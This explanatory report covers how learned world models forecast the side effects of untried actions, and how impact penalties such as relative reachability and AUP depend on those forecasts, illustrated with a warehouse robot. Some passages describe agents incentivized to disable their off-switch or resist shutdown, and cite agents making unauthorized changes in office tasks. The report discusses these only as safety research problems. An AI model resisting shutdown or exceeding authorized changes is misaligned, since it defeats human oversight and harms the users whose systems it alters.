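# Forecasting the side effects of untried actions with a learned world model

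## The problem of foreseeing harm without trying the action

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its surroundings that its task did not call for. The agent can be a robot or a program that acts on other software. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual illustration: a robot told to move a box may break a vase in its way, because an objective that mentions only the box does not penalize breaking the vase. Listing every unwanted side effect in advance takes a great deal of labor and still leaves gaps. Researchers have therefore looked for general methods, many of which require forecasting what an action will change before the agent takes it.

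A forecast has to come from some kind of experience. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behavior by acting and receiving rewards, ordinarily gets that experience by trial, so an agent learning which actions are harmful does the harm while it learns. Sometimes that is tolerable. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, distinguish reversible side effects, such as marks on a wall that someone can paint over, from irreversible ones, such as a broken vase. It is not tolerable in medicine, where Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out letting a partially trained system treat patients.

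The alternative is to learn only from records of what has already happened. An agent that does so does no damage while it learns, but it must rely on predictions for actions whose results nobody recorded. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that exploration can make learning from new trials unsafe, and that learning from a fixed dataset can also be unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

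### A robot, a rack and a strap

For example, a robot might carry crates from warehouse shelves to a loading bay. Its logs show only crates being carried along the aisles. Today a loaded rack blocks the short route. There is a gap beside the rack, but a strap that holds a tall stack of goods upright runs across the gap.

The robot can carry its crate around by another aisle, as it has often done. It could also push the loaded rack aside or cut the strap, but the logs contain no examples of either action, and no strapped loads at all. Pushing or cutting would save time, but either might bring a load down on the floor or on somebody.

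### States, actions and return

The *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of the crate and the racks. An *action* is what the robot does next. A *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that might increase when it delivers a crate and decrease slightly for each moment spent. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, and the *return* is the sum of all the rewards after this shrinking.

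In symbols, the state at step t is sₜ, the action aₜ and the reward rₜ. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. The return from the start of a run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected G, or average G over many runs. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This notation assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The assumption holds only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

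An agent's reward may leave out things that people care about. Leike and colleagues made this gap explicit by giving each of their test environments a second score that the agent never sees. In one of them, a small grid with a pushable box, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score also deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can push it out. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. This is unsurprising, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects. One such mechanism subtracts a penalty for the agent's impact from the reward, but the penalty can be no better than the forecast of that impact.

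### What a world model is and how it learns

A *world model* is a learned predictor of the next state, given the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses much the same definition, though usage varies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the term as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which combined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes outputs besides the next state, such as the reward and a separate safety cost.

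Training starts from logged transitions. Each one is a record (s, a, r, s′): the robot was in this state, took this action, received this reward and found itself in that next state. The training procedure feeds s and a into a neural network f, compares the output with the recorded s′, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole dataset D until the average error is small:

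Loss = average over all (s, a, s′) in D of ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

A model can also output a probability distribution over next states, P̂(s′ | s, a), and training then raises the probability it assigns to the recorded outcome. In both cases, the loss is averaged only over D. The robot's logs contain no pushed racks, so no term in the loss directly measures predictions about pushing one. The network's output for a push is a by-product of how it fitted the logged data.

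Records of what followed an action may not show what the action causes. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), the two coincide if the model receives the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the choice of action and its outcome. Suppose human operators drove the robot slowly whenever the floor was wet, and the state does not record wetness. Slow driving will then appear in the logs alongside skids, and the fitted model will predict skids from slow driving.

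An *untried action* is one that does not occur in the training data in states like the present one. The robot has driven forward thousands of times, and pushing the rack may take the same motor command, but the push is still untried because the robot has never given that command with a rack against its bumper.

*Extrapolation error* is the gap between prediction and truth for states and actions unlike those in the training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term for errors in estimates of value, the return to expect after a given action in a given state. In one of the paper's experiments, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged hopper. One collected data by acting, and the other learned from that data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial, although both used the same algorithm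 and the same stream of data. An agent that can act will try an action it overrates, get a lower return than predicted and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset never gets that correction. Errors in predicting the next state go uncorrected for the same reason, and this report uses the term for them as well.

### Three ways a forecast can fail

The worst problem arises when the model has no variable for the harm, as with cutting the strap. The robot's state lists the positions of the robot, the crate and the racks, but it has no entry for a strap or for whether a stack can stand without one. The model may correctly predict that the gap opens and the robot drives through, and still miss the harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish a state that suffices for the task from one that suffices for safety, because two situations can be identical with respect to reward and still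 differ in something that determines which action is safe. Some designs make this omission more likely. MuZero, a planning system that learned board games and video games, predicts only what its search uses, such as rewards and values, and is not trained to reproduce what it observes.

Ordinary products have the same fault. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe how a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it had classified the hair as dust. The problem surfaced only after the product went on sale in Asia.

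Madapathi's experiments partly measure how much the choice of variables matters. They use artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, linked by random causal graphs, so the true result of every action is known. A planner simulates each candidate action for three steps, rejects those predicted to push a designated safety variable over a threshold, and picks the best of the rest or takes no action. Madapathi scores its safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true equations and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions have no effect. In the 10-variable systems, a causally structured model built on the observed variables scored 0.25, against 0.31 for the best unstructured rival, a difference within the noise. The same architecture scored 0.68 when it had to learn its own internal variables, because setting an internal variable no longer corresponded to setting the intended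 real one. Those variables were misaligned, but omitting a variable altogether should do at least as much damage, since further training on the same records cannot supply it.

The loaded rack is a different case because the robot's state includes the racks' positions, which lets the model represent the harm. But the logs contain no pushes. The racks stayed still in every logged transition, so a network that copies each rack's position from one step to the next fits those data perfectly. Given a push as the action, the model may well predict that the rack will not move.

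A model can extrapolate badly even when the true relation is trivial. In an earlier task that Madapathi re-ran, each action set a variable directly to some value, and the model only had to predict that the variable would take that value. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, led the planner to an unsafe action 15.6% of the time when the dangerous values lay outside the range seen in training. The rate fell to 2.0% when the dangerous values lay inside that range. Two other networks trained the same way led to no unsafe actions in either version, so the network's architecture matters as well as the data.

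The side effects of some untried actions are easier to forecast than others. Madapathi also tested actions that set two variables at once, which never happened in training, and the structured model scored 0.18 against 0.28 for the best rival. Each variable had been set by itself in training, and a model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine what it learned from those cases. A model can't forecast a push on a loaded rack this way if its logs show only crates and aisles, because they don't contain the separate parts of that action.

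Carrying the crate round is the best-supported of the three actions, but its forecast can still fail because the route is long. To forecast many steps ahead, the model starts each prediction from the state it predicted at the previous step. A slight error in how far the crate leans at the first corner therefore carries into the forecast for the second. After enough such errors, the simulated crate may be in a position that no log contains, and the model is again extrapolating, even though the action is familiar.

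Levine and colleagues show how fast such errors can accumulate in a policy copied from expert records, where the mechanism is similar to that in a world model. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations like those in the records, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. This is because each step carries a chance of about ε of leading to unfamiliar situations, where all the remaining steps may go wrong. If the learner can instead collect expert corrections in the situations it actually reaches, the bound grows only as Hε.

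Even short forecasts contain errors. When Madapathi gave the structured model the true causal graph, its planner still scored 0.24 in the 10-variable systems and 0.34 in the 20-variable ones. Madapathi attributes the remaining gap to fitting mechanisms from noisy observations and starting forecasts from a noisy reading of the state.

A toppled stack looks the same whichever fault caused it. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong, and they warn that a collision alone is not enough to identify that stage. The remedy depends on the stage. More logs of crate-carrying may improve the long forecast, but they will do little for the push and nothing for the strap, which requires changing what the robot senses and represents.

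### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the world, which more data would not remove. When the robot takes a corner at its usual speed, the crate shifts on the forks by a slightly different amount each time. A larger log improves the estimate of this variation but doesn't reduce the variation. *Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt that comes from lack of data. Whether the loaded rack slides or tips when the robot pushes it at bumper height depends largely on weight, friction and leverage, and a few pushes would show which happens.

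A formula makes the split exact. Imagine all the models that fit the logs about equally well, and let m stand for one of them. For a single number in the next state, such as the tilt of the rack, the total variance of the forecast is

Var(s′) = E[Var(s′ | m)] + Var(E[s′ | m])

The first term, which is aleatoric, is the spread that each model predicts, averaged over the models. The second, which is epistemic, is the disagreement between the models' average predictions. Data on the push would shrink the second term and leave the first roughly unchanged.

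The boundary between the two depends on the choice of state. If bumps in the floor make the crate shift, a sensor for bumps would make some of the apparent randomness predictable. Omitting the strap from the state is more dangerous, because every candidate model then lacks it and all of them may predict that nothing falls. In that case both terms are small, so the forecast assigns high confidence to the wrong outcome.

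### What offline reinforcement learning can and cannot show

*Offline reinforcement learning* is the learning of a policy from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. Levine and colleagues describe it as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the behavior in the data, an agent must act differently from it, whereas most machine learning assumes that future cases will resemble the training cases. The robot in front of the rack faces the same problem. Because the agent can't test its predictions by trying actions, researchers in this field have had to study how much harm wrong predictions do, how fully a dataset covers the actions a plan would use, and how a planner can end up favoring actions whose predicted results are too optimistic. Their work provides more evidence on planning with a faulty model than any other line of research.

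Its usual tests are narrow, however. Many use a collection of datasets called D4RL, and within it three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which adds a medical task to these, explains that scores are customarily scaled so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still uses the same three bodies, along with a set of mazes. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the developers of earlier model-based methods had tested them only on locomotion, and suggests that this may explain why their performance collapsed on other kinds of task.

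The score is also an average of return, which can hide a rare disaster. A policy that delivers crates a little faster on every run but very occasionally topples a rack may outscore one that never topples anything. In the warehouse, the toppled rack might not even lower the return, since a side effect is by definition outside the task. The locomotion tests cannot show this problem. A hopper loses reward when it falls over, but its world contains only its body and a floor, so there is no rack or bystander to damage.

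Rare harms are also scarce in the data, and the Shanghai team points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a static training corpus. Wang and colleagues review two prominent model-based methods, MOPO and MOReL. They find good evidence that a model's reliability depends on which actions the new policy selects, but no evidence that any particular dataset covers rare hazards or that the models' confidence estimates are accurate for those hazards.

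Checking a finished policy raises the original problem again because, as Bista notes, measuring its true return usually means running it. Benchmark designers can do that in a simulator after training, but for the warehouse robot, directly checking a forecast about the rack means pushing the rack.

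## Choosing the measure of impact to forecast

Before a world model can forecast the size of an impact penalty, somebody has to define impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the definition into two choices. The *baseline* is the state to compare with, and the *deviation measure* is a number for how far the actual state lies from it. If the agent reaches state sₜ₊₁ when the baseline is bₜ₊₁, its total reward for step t is

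rₜ − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where d is the deviation measure and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The weight on the impact penalty is supposed to separate side effects from changes the task requires. Walking around a vase takes an agent only a moment, so a modest penalty for breaking it makes the detour worthwhile. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the same penalty. A hard rule against irreversible changes would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward.

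### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which works when only the agent causes change. Otherwise it also penalizes changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing them, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. To show this, they built a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Under two of the three deviation measures they tested, agents with the starting-state baseline took the customer's food away.

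The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline creates another problem, called *offsetting*. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many of the agents earned the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt.

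*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs a penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests.

Both inaction baselines work badly when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty by comparison. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that tasks needing continuous control require a baseline policy known to be safe, which is hard to design.

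### Inaction rollouts for delayed effects

The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. An *inaction rollout* addresses this by using a model to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, then comparing the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state.

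Turner and colleagues show how much the penalty can change when it is measured after a rollout of inaction instead of immediately. In their example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty measures the change in the agent's ability to collect 1 point for every step it stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, the value of that ability is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it waits one step, the value is γ/(1 − γ), because it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. If it keeps doing nothing throughout a rollout, it is shut down and the value is 0. The difference is then 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments.

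Turner and colleagues compare rollouts at a single future moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted sum of the differences between rollouts at all later steps. Both penalties depend on a multi-step forecast, in which errors can accumulate.

Rollouts also do not reward an agent for preventing harm it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes opening the door. Once the door is open, however, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline of inaction from the start, and preventing harmful offsetting by rewarding every state in which the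 task is complete.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm in those states. Many tasks also have no state that marks completion, and a reward that keeps arriving gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They also object to rollouts in which the agent acts once and then freezes, because an agent that jumps could not plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

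### Three deviation measures

Two of the three common measures rest on *reachability*. If N is the number of steps an agent takes to get from state x to state y, then

Reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

where γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. The result is 1 if x and y are the same state and 0 if the agent can never get from x to y.

*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline b from the actual state s:

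d(s, b) = 1 − Reach(s, b)

*Relative reachability* averages the loss of access over all the states x in the set of states S:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. Vᵣ(s) is the highest return the agent could get from s if r were its reward:

d(s, b) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s)|

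The warehouse from the earlier example can be reduced to four states. In G the robot is at the gap, in A it is in the other aisle, and in B it is at the loading bay, with the rack upright in all three. In F it is at the bay and the rack has fallen. The robot can move between G and A, or between A and B, in one step. Pushing the rack takes it from G to F in one step, and it has no way of lifting the rack again, so it cannot leave F. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

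| From | to G | to A | to B | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot is in G, and if it does nothing it stays there, so the stepwise baseline is G. The unreachability penalty is 1 − 0 = 1 for pushing the rack and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for moving into the aisle. For relative reachability,

push: ¼ (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0) = 0.6775

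aisle: ¼ (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.0475

For AUP, let one auxiliary reward pay 1 for every step the rack is upright and another pay 1 for every step the robot is at the bay. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The upright-rack reward is worth 10 from G or A and 0 from F. The bay reward is worth 10 from F and 9 from G or A, since the bay is one step away from either. The penalties are

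push: ½ (|10 − 0| + |9 − 10|) = 5.5

aisle: ½ (|10 − 10| + |9 − 9|) = 0

All three measures favor the aisle if the model predicts that the rack will fall. But if the model has learned to copy the rack's position from one step to the next, it predicts that a push leads to B. The relative reachability penalty for the push is then 0.0475, the same as for a harmless step into the aisle under the correct model, and the AUP penalty for the push drops from 5.5 to 0.5.

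Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, including disasters, which has an odd effect in the example. Almost half the penalty for entering the aisle arises because the robot is now one step further from knocking over the rack. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

### What separates the measures in tests

Unreachability has a serious weakness. Once an agent has done anything irreversible, the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In the pushable-box gridworld described earlier, the agent cannot restore the starting position whichever way it moves the box, so the unreachability penalty gave it no reason to keep the box out of the corner. This penalty failed with every baseline, while relative reachability and AUP succeeded.

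*Low impact agency* (2023) follows Krakovna and colleagues in expressing both relative reachability and AUP with a single formula, a weighted sum of differences in value. The two measures still differ mainly in that relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. Penalizing gains is useful because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

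Turner and colleagues compared variants of AUP on five gridworlds that tested for an irrecoverable crate, a collision with a person, a disabled off-switch, offsetting and interference. Full AUP passed all five. The original form of relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so these two design choices probably matter more than whether the measure uses states or goals.

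Nearly all the agents in that comparison planned with a perfect model, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of forecasting errors. The model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test because it could not simulate the delayed shutdown.

The *future-tasks* approach (Krakovna et al., 2020) is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later. It adds a reward for being able to reach randomly chosen goal states, but only to the extent that the agent could also have reached them after doing nothing. For each goal, the bonus is proportional to the expected value of γ^max(n, n′), where n is the number of steps to the goal from the actual state and n′ is the number from the baseline. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact version avoided both side effects and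 interference in the small gridworlds. A neural-network approximation was less reliable, causing 1.04 side effects per episode in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with 3 for an agent with no such bonus.

### What each measure requires of a world model

| Part of the penalty | What the model has to forecast |
|---|---|
| Inaction or stepwise baseline | What happens if the agent does nothing |
| Unreachability | Whether, and how quickly, the agent can return to the baseline |
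| Relative reachability | How quickly the agent can reach every state, from both the actual state and the baseline |
| AUP | The best return on each auxiliary goal, from both states |
| Future tasks | How quickly the agent can reach a sample of goals, from both states |

To calculate relative reachability, the model has to predict the result of the push and also what the robot could do afterward, including actions nobody has tried with a rack on the floor. The calculation covers pairs of states, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal.

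The original experiments mostly obtained these quantities by trial. In the 2018 experiments, the agent kept a table of reachabilities, which initially listed every state as unreachable from every other. After each move, the agent updated the table with any shorter routes it had found. An unfamiliar state therefore looked like a dead end and incurred a large penalty, but the agent had to enter it to find out whether it was one. The outcomes of doing nothing came from a perfect model of the environment.

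In the 2020 experiments, the agent learned those outcomes from its own experience. Where it had never tried doing nothing, it assumed that the state would stay the same. In the gridworlds, this gave results similar to those from an exact model. Under the same assumption in a warehouse, a stack's fall would count as the robot's impact even if the stack was about to fall anyway.

Turner and colleagues also learned their auxiliary values by acting. Their agent explored randomly for 4,000 episodes and then mostly chose the action that looked best for another 2,000 episodes. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, though 5 were enough in the crate gridworld. Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things, so wedging a crate in a corner makes a large share of them harder to achieve.

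### AUP in SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It never sees its side-effect score, which measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

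The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each resulting image into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. It then trained on the actual task with the AUP penalty, usually for another 3.9 million steps.

The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

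| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Building patterns, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | Similar to PPO's |

The best result came on the task that Turner and colleagues had used to tune their settings, and they tested the agents on the levels used for training. A much cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the removal task and in the building task with more green cells. But agents trained with it earned less reward on every task, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

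AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks without anyone specifying what to protect, which was a substantial advance in 2020. It did not solve the problem of untried actions, because the agent learned its values by acting in the environment for over a million steps with no penalty. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

Later work has gone in several directions. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, intended to carry over to new tasks. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out when a penalty of this general kind is the right thing to optimize. Suppose the agent has a fixed probability p of learning its true goal at each step. Until it does, the best policy maximizes

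(1 − p) · (expected reward in the present state) + p · (expected best return from here once the goal is known)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. They tested AUP against this standard in two gridworlds, since SafeLife was far too large for the exact methods they used.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) calculates a similar penalty from the values of imagined situations, with a stepwise baseline. It penalizes only losses, a design choice that failed the off-switch test in 2019. For language-model agents, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of evaluators, so the agent doesn't need to learn auxiliary values. However, their method raises λ only in response to each observed harm.

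### Harm to a variable the model omits

All of these measures give a difference of zero when the robot cuts the strap. The robot's state leaves out the strap, so the model represents a secured stack and an unsecured one as the same state, with the same reachability and value. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out more generally that penalties of this kind depend on a state representation good enough to calculate the deviation. One of their examples is a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians because its model covers travel time and collisions but not splashing.

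Learning the model from data may make such gaps harder to notice. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people who write a planning model by hand have to think about the part of the world it describes, and usually develop the goal alongside the model. People who use a learned model may not know which variables it contains, or may rely on it when it wrongly predicts that some harm is impossible.

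Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in general-purpose learned models, which could include many variables that nobody thought to mention in the goal. In one of their earlier planning problems, a robot truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal doesn't involve the animals, but the model includes the oil and its effects, so a planner can find a route that includes cleaning up some of the oil. That model was written by hand. Klassen and colleagues say that to get the same benefit from learned models, researchers should train them to predict more effects than the task needs.

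Adding variables does not ensure that the model predicts them well. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on predicting how a simulated environment changes. Their average success rate was 22 percentage points lower when an action changed something it did not name than when it changed only the things it named (two or more). On questions about how side effects spread, the models succeeded 38.28% of the time.

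### When every action changes something

A more detailed model can also make the penalty useless by making it large for every action. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes the exact position of almost everything, and a sufficiently accurate model will predict those changes. The agent then does best by standing still. Lindner and colleagues call this the *inaction incentive* and note that it gets stronger as agents get better at prediction, an ability they need to avoid side effects.

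Reducing the weight λ may not help. If the measure does not distinguish a fallen stack from a change in air currents, a weight low enough to let the agent move may also let it knock over the stack. The usual way to find a suitable weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

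Too high a penalty weight also keeps agents from completing their tasks in simple worlds. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary value zero. After scaling, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so agents with λ above 1 never reached it. In SafeLife, AUP agents stopped moving at the highest weights. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

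One possible remedy is to use coarser variables, such as whether a stack is standing instead of the position of each box. Another, which Lindner and colleagues take from work by Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. The robot's movements may affect the exact time at which each worker walks past without affecting the probability that a stack falls. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this comparison of probabilities into practice.

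The size of an effect alone is also a poor guide to its harm. In another of their examples, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. The model should therefore predict many variables, including the strap, but the deviation measure should give significant weight only to those that matter to people. Somebody has to supply those weights, which is some of the work that general penalties were meant to avoid.

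Another way to measure a software agent's impact is to count only the changes the user did not authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what an agent changed in a simulated office with what the user had authorized. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

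## Checking which untried actions the data can speak for

The robot has never pushed a warehouse rack, so its logs would be the same whether the racks were bolted to the floor or loose and top-heavy. A push would stop the robot and move nothing if the racks were bolted, but would bring one down if they were loose.

Bayes' rule shows how little the logs then contribute. With W₁ and W₂ for the two worlds and D for the logs,

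P(W₁ | D) / P(W₂ | D) = [P(D | W₁) / P(D | W₂)] · [P(W₁) / P(W₂)]

The logs are equally probable in both worlds, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. The ratio would still be 1 with ten times as many trips of the same kind. A forecast of the push therefore depends on an assumption someone adds to the data, or on whatever the network happens to output where the data don't constrain it.

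A person who notices that today's rack wasn't there yesterday might reasonably conclude that it isn't bolted down. This inference relies on knowing how racks get to new places, which the logs don't record.

### Models that ignore the action

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show that a model can fit its data perfectly without learning what actions do. Suppose the robot always takes action π(s) in state s, and let T(s, a) be the true next state. The predictor

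f(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has zero error on every logged transition, although its output doesn't depend on a. If the robot always turned away on reaching a rack, this predictor forecasts a turn even when the command is to push.

Trained models have a milder form of the fault. In one task that Nam and colleagues started from, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the recorded experts usually head for the block before pushing it. The models responded less to a change of command where the experts' behavior varied least. A model trained on these recordings also did poorly when the new task was just to steer around the block.

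Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a test of whether a model uses the action, which takes little compute. They shuffle the actions within a batch of recorded transitions and measure how much the model's error grows. If it grows by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring the action. They trained their own model on 200 simulated control tasks with very unequal amounts of footage. Further training that sampled the tasks equally raised the average ratio of shuffled to unshuffled error by 0.29.

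A model can pass the shuffle test and still respond to commands incorrectly. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real robot fails to pick up a piece of fruit, but the world model, given the same starting image and commands, produces a video of a successful grasp.

### Coverage of combinations

*Coverage* is how fully the data contain the states and actions that a plan would involve. Checking states and actions separately overstates coverage. The warehouse robot's data include driving forward and standing beside a rack, but not the combination of the two that would push the rack.

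Nam and colleagues built their benchmark around this gap. Each of its eight new tasks uses familiar positions, angles and commands in combinations that are rare in the training data. To confirm that the parts are familiar, they compare each variable (or small group of variables) in the new task with the training data:

- At least 99% of the new values must lie between the training minimum and maximum.
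- At least 95% must lie no further from the training average than 99% of the training data do, on a distance scale that allows for spread and correlation.
- At least 95% must fall where the training data are at least as dense as around their own sparsest 1%.

They then repeat the density check on the action, the agent's state and the object's state together. The share of new points that pass directly measures joint coverage, and it should be close to zero for a push on a rack. Density estimates become unreliable with many variables, so this check works best on a few variables chosen for their relevance to the harm.

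Nam and colleagues gave three models the true positions and angles instead of images, to separate errors in prediction from errors in interpreting images. The table shows how the error of a single prediction changed from the original task to the new one.

| New task | Handles an object? | Error, as a multiple of the error on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new route through a room | No | 0.01 to 1.03 |
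| Steer around the T-shaped block | No | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Move an arm around a box | No | 0.08 to 1.5 |
| Move a gripper without touching the cube | No | 0.06 to 30 |
| Push the block away from its usual goal | Yes | 13 to 52 |
| Push the block to a reversed angle | Yes | 70 to 476 |
| Pull a peg out instead of inserting it | Yes | 4 to 54 |
| Grip a cube by its edges instead of its faces | Yes | 0.6 to 1,026 |

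The largest multiples are partly due to tiny starting errors. The one model whose error fell on the edge-grip task had started with an error about a thousand times larger than those of the other two. But planning with these models also got worse on every object-handling task, while it stayed about as good or improved on tasks that involved only free movement. A robot that knows how to drive can probably forecast a new route across open floor, but its driving record is poor evidence about what happens when it touches something.

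### Assumptions that carry a forecast to a new action

*Smoothness* is the assumption that similar actions have similar results. In symbols, for some constant L,

‖T(s, a) − T(s, a′)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − a′‖

If the logs contain the result of a′, the result of a can differ from it by at most L times the distance between the two actions. This bound is reasonable for taking a corner slightly faster than usual, but it fails when objects make contact. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives the example of a gripper approaching a cube, where tiny differences in the approach determine whether it grasps the cube, misses it or pushes it away.

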